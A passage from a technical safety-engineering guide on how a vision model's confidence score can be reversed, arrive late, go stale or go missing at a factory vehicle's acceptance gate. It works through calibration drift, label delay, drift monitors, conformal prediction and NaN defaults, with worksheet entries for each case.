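In the packing hall, inversion has a different cause. The model is right 79.5% of the time there, but the margins are lopsided, so the theorem does not apply. A team therefore cannot rule out inversion in a group just because the model is usually right.

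### Image models and their worst groups

Jones and colleagues tested the idea on five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text, each with a known misleading cue. They trained ordinary classifiers, grouped the test data by correct label and cue, and raised the confidence threshold. Average accuracy improved on all five datasets. One of them, CelebA, contains celebrity photographs. The task was to identify hair colour, and the misleading cue was gender. Accuracy in the worst CelebA group fell as the threshold rose, which means that wrong answers in that group tended to score higher than right ones.

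The other datasets gave milder results. On three of them, the worst group's accuracy rose at some thresholds and fell at others. On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from full to half, while the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%.

In one of the mixed cases, the classifier had to detect fluid around the lung. Doctors commonly treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have the fluid but no tube, some of whom haven't been diagnosed yet.

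Training for equal accuracy across groups, by minimising the loss on the worst group, largely solved the problem. Raising the threshold then improved the worst group's accuracy too, though small gaps remained on two datasets. To use this method, someone must label the groups in the training data, and so must already know about the cue.

More recent models still show a weaker form of the fault, in which the score ranks answers unevenly but does not reverse their order. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) tested three image-text models, as released, on bird photographs with matching and mismatched backgrounds. They set the gate to accept about 80% of answers. With OpenAI's CLIP, 28.1% of the accepted answers in the worst group were wrong, compared with 22.7% if the same numbers of right and wrong acceptances had been spread across the groups at random. Changing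 only the background moved the score, so the score partly reflected the background rather than the bird.

### Language models

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) reports the clearest recent case, though from a very small test. Six language models tried to match three handwritten exam answers about happiness to their authors' ages and sexes. The 17-year-old had written the most formal answer, and most of the models took formality as a sign of an adult. Over 1,081 sessions, stated confidence was unrelated or inversely related to accuracy in five of the six models.

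Confidence also ranked the models in the wrong order. Given no information about where the texts came from, DeepSeek V4 was right 23% of the time with an average confidence of 88%, while Claude Fable 5 was right 94% of the time with an average confidence of 67%. A system that used the more confident model's answer would tend to follow the worse model. Lee chose the texts because they contradict a stereotype, so the result shows how this reversal can happen, but not how common it is.

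*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) found that adding misleading material to problems from a graduate economics exam did the most damage on those that the models had rated as easy. A gate that relied on these ratings would have let those problems through.

Confidence scores with no useful order are easier to find than reversed ones. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026), in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, audited the on-device language model that Apple offers to app developers. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, and its AUROC was 0.471 (95% interval 0.456 to 0.485). This is technically an inversion, but for a gate the scores are effectively unordered. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

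*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) offers the explanation that the network components producing the stated confidence respond to the answer the model has given, and hardly at all to whether that answer is true. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with a plausible wrong one, those components behaved in much the same way.

In other tests, right answers usually scored higher than wrong ones. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.956 for a DeepSeek model and 0.937 for a Claude Sonnet model when confidence was stated along with the answer. The test had only 99 trivia questions, and DeepSeek got about nine wrong, so its figure depends on very few errors.

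*Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) is sturdier, with 1,273 questions. Its results also show why AUROC should not be the only acceptance test:

| Model | AUROC | Answers scored 0.90 or more | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| JEV 1.13 | 0.901 | 877 | 15 (1.7%) |
| Solar Decide | 0.811 | 1,017 | 110 (10.8%) |
| Kev 4B | 0.784 | 199 | 6 (3.0%) |

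Solar Decide has a better AUROC than Kev 4B, but a gate at 0.90 would be wrong more than three times as often with Solar Decide. This is possible because AUROC averages over every threshold, while the vehicle uses only one.

These results suggest that whether right answers score higher than wrong ones depends heavily on the questions. An AUROC measured on ordinary cases gives little assurance about cases where appearances mislead, and a team has to search for those deliberately.

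### Confidence and uncertainty swapped at an interface

Engineers disagree about which way the scale should run. Rabanser and Papernot accept an answer when its score is at or above the threshold. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses a risk score and accepts an answer when that score is at or below the threshold. Both conventions work, but connecting a module built for one to a gate built for the other reverses every decision. This fault is the closest to the change of sign that Molloy and McDermid meant by "reverse".

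Suppose the vision model sends its entropy, a common measure of uncertainty, where the gate expects a confidence score. For a two-class score q, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

The reversal turns scores of 0.99, 0.90 and 0.60 into 0.08, 0.47 and 0.97. All three new scores lie between 0 and 1, so a range check would pass them. The gate, with its threshold at 0.95, would accept only the 500 verdicts that used to score 0.60, of which 200 are wrong, and refer the other 9,500. The operator would notice the change within the hour.

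The fault is much harder to notice if the engineers set the threshold to accept a fixed share of answers, as Sahoo and colleagues did. A gate that accepts the top 80% would still accept 8,000 verdicts and refer 2,000. But it would accept all 2,000 verdicts that it should refer, which include 350 errors, and 6,000 of the verdicts that used to score 0.99, which include about 60 more. Accepted errors would rise from 80 to 410, and the AUROC would be 0.15, which is one minus its usual value.

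A programmer can test for this reversal without running the model by entering two made-up pairs of logits at the interface, one pair far apart and the other nearly equal. The gate should accept the first pair and refer the second. The written design intent should also state which end of the scale means high confidence.

### Why rescaling cannot restore the order

Temperature scaling is no help against inversion in a two-class model. A larger difference between the two logits gives a larger corrected score at every positive temperature:

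| Temperature | Bay verdicts (0.99 before scaling) | Aisle verdicts (0.60 before scaling) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9999 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

With two classes, the two scores approach each other as the temperature rises but never cross. They can cross with three or more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example in which two answers score 0.576 and 0.512 at a temperature of 1, and 0.411 and 0.428 at a temperature of 3. But such crossings require finely matched logits and are too rare to rely on.

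Isotonic regression can even hide the fault. If it were applied to the whole site after the swap, it would move the 0.99 verdicts to 0.966. It would also merge the other two levels at 0.9225, because its fitted values can't fall as the score rises. Each new value matches the observed share of right answers in its group, so the ECE would fall from 0.039 to zero. But the gate would still accept the same 8,000 verdicts, including the same 275 errors.

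Changing the formula does not help either. Sahoo and colleagues note that with two classes, the softmax score, the entropy and the gap between the logits all rank the answers identically.

Separate temperatures for separate places are an exception. A temperature of 11.3 would bring the bay's scores back to 0.60, and one of 0.088 would bring the aisle's back to 0.99. This works only because the engineers know where the bay ends and the aisle begins, and because each place has a single score. Scores made with different temperatures may also end up in a worse order at a shared gate. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling such scores changes the risk-coverage curve.

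Otherwise, ranking right answers above wrong ones requires new information. When Rabanser and Papernot compared methods on small photographs in 100 classes, temperature scaling improved calibration but barely changed which answers a gate would accept. Averaging five separately trained networks helped most. For the Apple model, Pandey and colleagues asked each question five times and used the agreement between the answers as the score. This raised the AUROC from 0.529 for stated confidence to 0.749 on trivia, and from 0.519 to 0.789 on school mathematics.

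Agreement among repeated answers fails as a confidence score when the model makes the same mistake every time. Phillips and colleagues found many such answers. For one model on biomedical questions, a gate that relied on entropy could not get the error rate below 15% while accepting a useful share of answers. They improved on this by adding a small classifier, trained on the model's internal signals to predict whether the answer is right. An ensemble for the factory could also agree on a wrong answer, because five networks trained on the same pictures may all mistake reflective film for floor.

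### Tests and the worksheet entry

The operator's existing reviews already contain a warning. Referred verdicts at 0.60 should be wrong more often than those at 0.90, and on an ordinary day they are, with error rates of 40% and 10%. After the swap, only 1% of the verdicts at 0.60 are wrong. An engineer who looked at that figure alone might conclude that the score is underconfident but harmless.

The daily random sample of 1,000 accepted verdicts is enough to detect the fault, because it should contain about 10 errors and now contains about 34. About 25 of those come from the bay, so the sample also shows where the fault is if the log records where each picture came from.

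A team should then plot the curve and compute the AUROC for each area separately. Small areas may have too few errors for this. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) reports an AUROC only when at least five answers are right and at least five are wrong, and even then the estimate is rough.

The areas on the site plan may also be the wrong way to group the pictures. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across groups of chest X-rays found by a search algorithm, a wider range than across groups defined by the patients' records. The factory could similarly search for clusters of similar-looking pictures with many confident errors. If someone already suspects a cue, such as film on a pallet, it is quicker to photograph the same pallet with and without film and check whether the film raises the score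 for "path clear".

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Node | Score sent from the vision model to the gate |
| Parameter | Confidence score |
| Guideword | Reverse |
| Deviation | Inverted order: a smaller share of the day's reviewed verdicts is wrong at 0.60 than at 0.90, or the AUROC in any area is below 0.5 |
| Causes | A cue that misleads in one area, such as film that looks like floor; retraining only on referred pictures; a module that sends uncertainty in place of confidence |
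| Consequences | The vehicle drives on 275 wrong verdicts a day instead of 80 in the worked case, 200 of them in one bay; the operator checks clear paths; raising the threshold increases the error rate in the packing hall |
| Safeguards | The laser scanner, provided that it can stop the vehicle by itself and that reflective film does not mislead it too |
| Actions | Test the scanner on wrapped pallets (control engineer); add the interface test to every software release (control engineer); record the area of each sampled verdict (operations manager); compare AUROC by area before installing a retrained model, and add accepted pictures to its training data (perception engineer) |

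## Late: the score no longer fits current conditions

The guideword "late" covers a score that misses its deadline and one that arrives on time but is based on an outdated calibration. A missed deadline is immediately visible in the timestamps, but an outdated calibration can take weeks to find.

### Scores that arrive after the decision

Some remedies for a badly ordered score are slow because they run several networks on each picture or ask one model the same question repeatedly. If such a method takes 300 milliseconds, the factory vehicle, moving at 2 metres a second, travels 0.6 metres before the score arrives.

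Suppose also that the stretch of path being examined starts 1.5 metres ahead when the camera takes the picture, and that the vehicle needs 1 metre to stop. It can travel half a metre before it has to brake, so the score must arrive within 250 milliseconds. If the score takes 300 milliseconds, the vehicle will stop 0.1 metres inside the stretch even if the gate refers the verdict correctly. A cruder score that takes 50 milliseconds might be safer. Slowing down also helps, because at 1 metre a second the same brakes stop the vehicle in 0.25 metres and the deadline becomes 1.25 seconds.

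The team should measure delay from when the camera takes the picture, because transfers and queues add to it. They should count the scores that miss the deadline rather than rely on the average delay, since even if 99% of 10,000 daily scores arrive in time, 100 do not. A gate that reuses the last score when a new one is late is especially dangerous, because a vehicle turning a corner would act on a 0.99 meant for the aisle it just left. If each score includes the number and time of its picture, the gate can reject any that are too old.

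### Why a calibration goes out of date

A calibration can fail although nobody has touched the model. One cause is a change in the mix of inputs. In the loading-bay example, the bay supplied 500 of the 8,000 verdicts scored 0.99 and half of the 80 errors. If the bay gets busier and supplies 1,500 of the 8,000, with the same error rate in each place as before, the errors rise to about 155 a day, or 1.9%. No picture has become harder. The score was right only on average, over a mixture that no longer exists. (Unfamiliar inputs can also inflate the score at once, which belongs under "more".)

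Prevalence, here the share of pictures in which the path is blocked, can change too. Suppose that clear and blocked paths look the same as ever, but blocked ones become more common. If π is the old share and π′ the new one, a score q that used to be correct for "path clear" should now be q′, where

$$\frac{q'}{1-q'} = \frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{(1-\pi')/\pi'}{(1-\pi)/\pi}$$

If the share of blocked paths rises from 10% to 20%, the odds that a path is clear, before anyone looks at the picture, fall from 9:1 to 4:1. The odds of a clear path at every score are therefore multiplied by 4/9.

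| Score | Share right when 10% of paths are blocked | Share right when 20% are blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 97.8% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 80% |
| 0.60 | 60% | 40% |

Accepted errors double from 80 to 160 a day. The AUROC stays at 0.85 because the score distributions for clear paths and blocked paths are unchanged, so a site that tracked only ranking would miss the increase. Prevalence can also fall. *A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) reports that a cardiovascular risk model came to predict too many cases over time, which fits a long decline in the disease among British patients, though the error was not large.

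The third kind of change is concept drift, in which the right answer for the same picture changes. Suppose the factory gives the vehicle a wider trailer. A box at the edge of the aisle that used to be outside the vehicle's path is now in the way, although the picture is identical.

At real sites, these causes rarely occur separately. *Beyond P-Values* (2026), a paper on hospital AI, lists changes in patients, disease prevalence, measurement and working practices, and adds that clinicians may change what they do in response to the model.

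### Decay in four hospital systems

In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) followed four clinical prediction systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models, their inputs or their thresholds in that time. System A, which made 1.24 million predictions, estimated whether a patient would need intensive care within 24 hours.

The study measured calibration by its slope. If a model's scores were correct, the log-odds of the outcome would equal the log-odds of the score. The slope b and intercept a describe the departure from that:

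$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

Here q is the score and p is the observed share. A slope below 1 means the scores are too extreme. *Perioperative risk scores* gives the example of a model that predicts a risk near 100% for a group of patients in which 75% have the outcome.

| System | Calibration slope: validation / first six months / later | AUROC: same periods | Usual wait for outcomes |
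|---|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration | 1.01 / 0.88 / 0.71 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.78 | 1–3 days |
| B: sepsis | 0.99 / 0.86 / 0.69 | 0.80 / 0.79 / 0.75 | 3–14 days |
| C: diagnosis | 1.02 / 0.93 / 0.85 | 0.84 / 0.83 / 0.82 | 2–8 weeks |
| D: risk from scans | 1.03 / 0.95 / 0.89 | 0.86 / 0.83 / 0.79 | 7–30 days |

After six months, System A's ranking had barely changed, but its slope had already fallen to 0.88. If the factory's score had System A's final slope of 0.71 and an intercept of zero, verdicts scored 0.99 would be right 96.3% of the time, which means nearly four errors per 100 verdicts instead of one. System D's ranking worsened more than that of the other systems.

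Kopanitsa also looked for conditions that accompanied the decay. For System A, the standardised regression coefficients for calibration slope were −0.42 for missing inputs and −0.35 for late data, but only −0.05 for changes in patient demographics. Many of the missing items were recent vital signs and laboratory results still pending when the model ran. So the two meanings of "late" can be connected, because slow data can spoil a calibration that engineers fitted to complete data. These associations come from a single organisation and do not prove that late data caused the decay, but they are a good reason for the factory to log dropped and delayed pictures, which requires no labelling.

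*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* applied an unchanged 2016 model of severe tooth loss to later surveys, and here too the model's ranking held up better than its calibration. For every 100 cases the model predicted, about 101 occurred in 2016 and 79 in 2024. The AUROC fell only from 0.864 to 0.850.

### What label delay costs the factory

A label is a verified outcome, in this case someone's finding on whether the path was clear. Suppose the error rate among the vehicle's accepted verdicts rises from 1% by 0.1 percentage points a day until it reaches 3% on day 20, then stays there. The gate still accepts 8,000 verdicts a day.

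| Day | Error rate | Errors accepted that day | Total errors above the usual 80 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 80 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5% | 120 | 120 |
| 10 | 2.0% | 160 | 440 |
| 15 | 2.5% | 200 | 960 |
| 20 | 3.0% | 240 | 1,680 |
| 24 | 3.0% | 240 | 2,320 |

With immediate labels, an alarm set at a 2% error rate would sound on day 10, after 440 excess errors. If an outside team labels the pictures and takes 14 days to return the results, the alarm would sound on day 24, after 2,320 excess errors. The error rate would by then be 3%, although the latest report would show 2%.

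This calculation ignores sampling noise, as if someone checked every accepted verdict. A sample of 1,000 from day 10 would contain 20 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about 4, so a real alarm could come some days earlier or later.

A hospital that predicts 30-day outcomes has to wait for them, but the factory's delay is mostly due to staffing. If the operator finished checking each day's sample of 1,000 accepted verdicts by the next day, the alarm would sound on day 11, after 528 excess errors.

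### Comparing new inputs with the training data

A monitor that looks only at inputs doesn't have to wait for labels. SafeML is a family of such monitors, designed for safety-related systems. Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2023), in *Scope Compliance Uncertainty Estimate*, describe the procedure:

1. Before deployment, engineers record how the values of each input feature are distributed in the training data.
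2. In operation, the monitor collects a window of recent inputs.
3. It measures the statistical distance between the window and the training data, and tests whether chance could explain it.
4. If the distance is well above a threshold, the system takes some other action, such as calling an operator.

The original version gave no guidance on the size of the window or the threshold, so *Keep your Distance* (2022) tried to provide some. For simulated driving data, one calculation gave 120 inputs. Farhad and colleagues got 140 with a method that assumed nothing about the shape of the distribution. The factory vehicle would collect 140 pictures in about 20 minutes if its verdicts were spread evenly over the day.

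SafeML assumes that accuracy falls as the distance grows. Farhad and colleagues fitted a curve from distance to error rate, using deliberately corrupted pictures. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 2)* (2024) reports such estimates. The estimated uncertainty was between 0 and 0.11 on batches of traffic signs, and between 0.88 and 1 on house numbers, which the model had never seen. For a person detector, it was at most 0.15 on familiar photographs and about 0.44 on street scenes. These results show that the estimate can be used to distinguish the datasets, but the article doesn't compare the 0.44 with the detector's actual error rate on the street scenes, which a safety engineer would need to know.

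In *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025) later fed SafeML's output into a probabilistic model of a simulated line of self-driving vehicles. The vehicles switched to a simpler form of cruise control when a traffic sign looked unfamiliar. Arshadizadeh and colleagues note that DIN SPEC 92005, a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, cites SafeML, though a citation isn't evidence of how well the method works.

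Recent tests of input monitors gave discouraging results for default settings. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, ran five common detectors once a day for 30 simulated days on census records that had not drifted. The population stability index, which compares histograms and is popular in industry, raised an alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50 records, on about 12 days with batches of 150, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. Maximum mean discrepancy rarely gave a false alarm but missed nearly all the drift that Singh introduced. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test did best, with under one false alarm a month and a detection rate of up to 90% for the largest shift. Singh shifted only one feature, people's ages, in one dataset, so the ranking may not hold for camera pictures.

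Even a perfect input monitor would answer a different question from the one the team is asking, as three changes to the factory show:

| Change | Input monitor | Error rate among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| The loading bay closes | Alarm | Falls from 1% to 0.5% |
| The loading bay supplies three times as many verdicts | Alarm | Rises from 1% to 1.9% |
| The vehicle gets a wider trailer | Silent | Rises, because boxes at the edge are now in the way |

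When the bay closes, the pictures change and the monitor correctly detects the change, even though the vehicle has become safer. An alarm is therefore a reason to check calibration, but it does not show that calibration has failed. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) makes the same point about financial and other risk models.

As the trailer example shows, a score can stop fitting current conditions without the monitor raising an alarm. The monitor's output depends only on the pictures, so if their distribution stays the same, the distribution of the output does too, even if the correct answers change. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) makes this argument and confirms it in tests, where changing only the relationship between the inputs and the correct answers moved none of its indicators. *Causal Parametric Drift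 Simulation* (2026) gradually weakened the link between an input and the outcome. The classifier's precision fell substantially, but two standard monitors did not reach their alarm levels.

A study of surgical patients suggests that this can happen outside simulations. *Prediction of moderate-to-severe postoperative thirst in general anesthesia patients* tested an unchanged model on 152 later patients. Neither the six inputs nor the outcome rate had changed significantly, and the AUROC was still 0.88, but the calibration slope was 0.58. With so few patients, the tests could have missed a modest change in the inputs, so the cause remains unclear.

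Chambers's presentation recommends real-time drift detection in its "drift" entry, and warns that an anomaly detector may fail along with the main model if both were trained on similar data. A team that adopts drift detection should also check how the detector behaves when the correct answers change but the images don't.

### Labelled audits

An audit compares scores with outcomes, so it can detect all three kinds of change if the labels are right and the sample represents the verdicts the vehicle acts on. Someone who labels pictures without knowing about the wider trailer will mark the newly blocked paths as clear. Outcomes can also mislead. Kopanitsa points out that a warning may lead to treatment that prevents the predicted event. A factory that counted only collisions would record a "clear" verdict as right even when a worker had jumped out of the way.

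Auditors who test repeatedly need a stricter alarm threshold than those who test once. In *A grouped calibration test for logistic regression* (2026), testing the accumulating data ten times, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, gave a 21% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the ten tests reduced this to 3%. The test detected a model with a slope of 0.8 in 99% of simulations after 2,000 patients.

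Its statistic accumulates from the day of deployment, so the paper advises restarting it each month or quarter. In the factory example, if the drift followed 100 stable days, the error rate averaged since deployment would not reach 2% until day 119 of the drift, while the daily rate reaches 2% on day 10.

*When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) proposes a monitor that users can check as often as they like. It works like a gambler betting that calibration has changed, and it raises an alarm when the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. As long as calibration is stable, the bets are fair and the chance of ever raising an alarm is at most one in 20. On artificial data, the monitor needed an average of 77 outcomes to detect a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for a change that began in one region and spread. An older detector, ADWIN, was faster in every case and had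 fewer false alarms in this test, but it does not guarantee a limit on the chance of a false alarm over indefinite use. Farran's monitor also reacts when calibration improves, and a long stable period makes it slower to detect a later change.

With 1,000 labels a day, even 1,919 outcomes take about two days to collect. If the labels arrive 14 days late, a faster statistical test can save the factory little time.

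Other label-based methods suit slow drift or help with diagnosis. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) applies a control chart to image classifiers, keeping a running total of the evidence against calibration so that small daily discrepancies add up. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) tests whether a model's risk has risen too far above its nominal level and ignores harmless shifts. *What Changed?* (2026) distinguishes a change in the inputs from a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Its monitor took 500 to 1,650 samples on an artificial benchmark, with no false alarms or misses, while an earlier monitor, WATCH, raised its alarm after 34 to 51. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) uses field evidence to update a component's safety argument during operation.

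*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) describes a way to estimate calibration when labels arrive very slowly, using patterns in new data such as the average risk score. This method relies on the relation between those patterns and calibration, which may also have changed.

### Recalibration on a schedule

Refitting the calibration at regular intervals relies on the next period resembling the data used for the refit. *Generalization, Cross-ICU Transfer, and Explainability of a Mortality and Time-to-Discharge Framework* sets out a plan for intensive care. A hospital fits a simple logistic correction to 6 to 12 months of its own admissions, checks the slope, the intercept and the ratio of observed to expected deaths every quarter, and refits when any of them falls outside a set tolerance.

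A quarterly check would be too slow for the factory. If the drift began just after one check, there would be 12,880 excess errors by day 90. Frequent refits use outdated data when the labels are late. Suppose the engineers refit the score on day 24 using the latest 30 days of labels. Because of the 14-day delay, these labels cover the period from 19 days before the drift began to day 10, and the average error rate over that period is 1.18%. The refit lowers the score from 0.99 to 0.988, but only 97% of the verdicts with this score are now right.

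Even a perfect refit wouldn't reduce the errors. As with temperature scaling, the corrected score of 0.97 would still pass the gate, so the vehicle would keep accepting 240 errors a day. Raising the threshold above 0.97 would refer every verdict. The site needs a response that doesn't depend on the gate, such as halving the speed or closing the affected area until a retrained model is ready.

Recalibration has had mixed results in practice. *Emerging algorithmic bias* evaluated three models of surgical outcomes on data from 2014 to 2023 and recalibrated each model whenever a monitor triggered an update. The mortality model needed two updates, the pneumonia model four and the readmission model six. The updates restored both calibration and accuracy in the readmission model, but in the other two they stabilised calibration without restoring accuracy. The readmission model needed two updates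 in 2014, two in 2020 and none in several other years, so an annual schedule would have been unnecessary in some years and too slow in others.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of a single score, and the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate. To get a 90% rate from 99 labelled pictures, an engineer measures how badly the model's output fits the right answer for each picture, for example as one minus the share the model gives that answer. The 90th smallest of these misfits becomes the cut-off. For a new picture, the set includes every answer whose misfit is no greater than the cut-off. The factory's gate could accept a verdict when the set contains only "clear" and refer it otherwise.

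The method works with any model, however badly calibrated. Its guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning the old pictures and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drift violates this condition because the new pictures differ systematically from the old ones.

Even without drift, the error rate at a gate can be higher than the guarantee suggests, because the guarantee applies to all pictures together. Suppose the sets contain the right answer 96% of the time, and one picture in five gets a set with both answers. A set with both answers always contains the right one, so all the misses fall on the other four-fifths of the pictures, where the error rate is 5%, not 4%.

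Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès introduced in 2021, drops the exchangeability condition and corrects itself from its own mistakes. El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, studied what happens when the outcomes arrive τ predictions late. The rule becomes

$$\alpha_{t+\tau} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \text{err}_t)$$

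where α is the target share of misses, α_t is the working level used to build the set, γ is a step size, and err_t is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 if it did not. With a target of 10% and a step size of 0.01, each miss lowers the working level by 0.009, which makes later sets larger. Each success raises it by 0.001.

Over a long enough run, the share of misses approaches the target whatever the data, but how long that takes depends heavily on the delay, τ. For a target of 10%, a step size of 0.016 and 7,000 predictions, El Halabi and Brandt's formula guarantees a miss rate within 0.8 percentage points of the target when τ is 1. When τ is 40, it guarantees only that the rate is within 33 points, which is useless. At the factory, 14 days correspond to 140,000 verdicts. Even if someone labelled every one, guaranteeing a miss rate within one percentage point of the target would take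 about 220 years. The formula gives a worst-case bound, and most of the simulations came much closer to the target.

Coverage can also be poor for weeks even when its long-run average is good. In the simulations, coverage dropped after each sudden change, and the drop was generally deeper when feedback was slower. But recovery did not always take longer with slower feedback. After the largest jump in the average, it took 131 steps with a delay of 5 and 114 with a delay of 40, perhaps because the researchers had chosen larger step sizes for the longest delays.

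El Halabi and Brandt suggest dividing the delay by the time over which conditions stay related. In their simplest simulation, the correlation remaining after the delay is e^(−r), where r is that ratio. If the factory's lighting followed such a pattern with a memory of two days, a 14-day delay in labels would give a ratio of 7. About 0.1% of the correlation would remain, so the correction would be based on conditions that no longer held. The ratio was much less informative when the simulated conditions switched abruptly between two states. All of these experiments used artificial forecasting errors, not a working system.

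In the factory, the adaptive method also shifts work to the operator. Larger sets contain both answers more often, so referrals rise, as they do with an underconfident score.

### The worksheet entries

An outdated calibration often first appears as a score that is too high or too low, so it may trigger the alarms for "more" and "less". It still needs its own row because refitting the score once will not help for long if conditions keep changing. The slow score also needs its own row because a different engineer will have to fix it.

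| Field | Late arrival | Outdated calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Node | Score sent from the vision model to the gate | Score sent from the vision model to the gate |
| Parameter | Confidence score | Confidence score |
| Guideword | Late | Late |
| Deviation | The score arrives more than 250 milliseconds after the camera takes the picture | The error rate among accepted verdicts has risen from 1% to 2% or more since the last calibration |
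| Causes | Repeated sampling; queues; a slow network | A new mix of pictures; more blocked paths; a change in what counts as blocked; labels or inputs that arrive late |
| Consequences | The vehicle stops inside the stretch it was checking, or acts on the score of an earlier picture | 2,320 excess errors before the alarm sounds, if labels take 14 days |
| Safeguards | The laser scanner, provided that it can stop the vehicle by itself | The laser scanner, on the same condition; an input monitor gives early warning of some causes |
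| Actions | Make the gate reject scores that are past their deadline (control engineer); report the number of late scores each day (perception engineer) | Label each day's sample by the next day (operations manager); give the calibration an expiry date, and end it early after any change to vehicles, lighting or layout (operations manager); treat an input alarm as a call for an immediate labelled check (perception engineer); set a reduced speed for use until the check is complete (control engineer) |

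## No: the score is missing, frozen or intermittent

The guideword "no" applies when the gate has no usable probability for the current verdict. Software can detect most forms of this deviation immediately, but the deviation becomes dangerous when a program between the model and the gate substitutes a number for the missing probability.

### How absence looks to the gate

| Form of absence | What the gate receives | How it can pass for a real score |
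|---|---|---|
| No message | Nothing | The gate reuses the last score |
| Invalid number | "Not a number" (NaN), or a value outside 0 to 1 | The comparison with the threshold goes the wrong way |
| Frozen or saturated score | The same value every time | The value is within the valid range |
| Default | A number that other software has filled in | It looks exactly like a real score |
| No score on offer | An error, an empty field or a null | A later calculation turns the empty field into a number |

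NaN is the value computers store for a calculation with no defined result, such as infinity divided by infinity. Softmax can produce it because it exponentiates the logits. Half-precision arithmetic, which many networks use for speed, rounds anything much above 65,504 to infinity, and e¹² is about 163,000. With logits of 12 and 7.4, a carelessly written softmax therefore divides infinity by infinity and returns NaN, where the correct score is 0.99. Standard libraries prevent this by first subtracting the largest logit from every logit, which leaves the scores unchanged.

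If the score is NaN, the outcome depends on how the programmer wrote the gate. Any check of whether NaN is above, below or equal to a number returns "false". The rule "accept if the score is at least 0.95, otherwise refer" therefore refers a NaN, while "refer if the score is below 0.95, otherwise accept" accepts it. The two rules agree on every real number, so a test with ordinary scores cannot distinguish them.

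A frozen score passes a range check, and it also passes an age check if each message has a fresh timestamp. The factory's operator would immediately notice a score stuck at 0.60 because referrals would rise sharply. A score stuck at 0.99 lets through all 430 errors a day without sending the operator any referrals.

Real scores have many decimal places, so a few identical values in a row suggest that the score is frozen. Rounding weakens this check. In the example, 80% of scores are 0.99, so an alarm would have to wait for about 55 identical scores in a row to limit false alarms to one in 100 days, even if verdicts were independent. A simpler check is to run the model on a stored picture that it is known to score at 0.60. If the software does this every ten minutes, a score frozen at 0.99 lets through about three errors before the test detects it.

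The stored picture bypasses the camera, so it cannot reveal a camera that keeps sending the same image. Qi and colleagues list a camera health monitor, such as a check for blank images, as a measure against permanent loss of sensor data in their underwater vehicle. They list other measures against a brief loss, including a second guidance system that uses sound. The same distinction is useful for scores. One missing score calls for a referral, but a hundred in a row mean something has broken, and the vehicle should slow down or stop while someone repairs it.

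### The factory vehicle with 200 missing scores

If 200 scores a day never reach the gate and the software fills in a default, the effect depends on the default and on which scores are missing.

| Missing scores | Default | Referrals | Wrong verdicts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2,000 | 80 |
| 200 from the 0.60 group | 1.0 | 1,800 | 160 |
| 200 at random | 1.0 | 1,960 | 87 |
| 200 from the 0.60 group | 0 | 2,000 | 80 |
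| 200 at random | 0 | 2,160 | 78 |

In the 0.60 group, 40% of verdicts are wrong, so if 200 of their scores are missing, a default of 1.0 admits 80 more errors and doubles the total. A random loss of the same size removes the scores from 2% of each group: 160 verdicts at 0.99, 30 at 0.90 and 10 at 0.60. The gate would have accepted the 160 anyway. The other 40 contain three errors from the 0.90 group and four from the 0.60 group, so the default admits seven more errors.

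Scores may go missing more often for some pictures than for others. A weak radio link probably drops scores regardless of what is in the picture, but a processing time limit drops scores for the pictures that take longest, which may be cluttered scenes on which the model would have been unsure. A team can check this by keeping the pictures that arrived without a score and running the model on them later.

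Calibration figures are a poor guide to how much harm a default does. If the log records the defaults as scores, marking 200 random verdicts as 0 adds about 0.019 to the ECE, because 95.7% of them are right. Marking 200 verdicts from the 0.60 group as 1.0 adds only 0.008, even though this doubles the accepted errors and the default of 0 admits none.

A default of 0 looks like the cautious choice, and for this gate it is, as long as the operator can take the extra referrals. Other users of the same score would need a different number:

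- **An object detector** that discards low-scoring boxes would delete a person whose score defaulted to 0.
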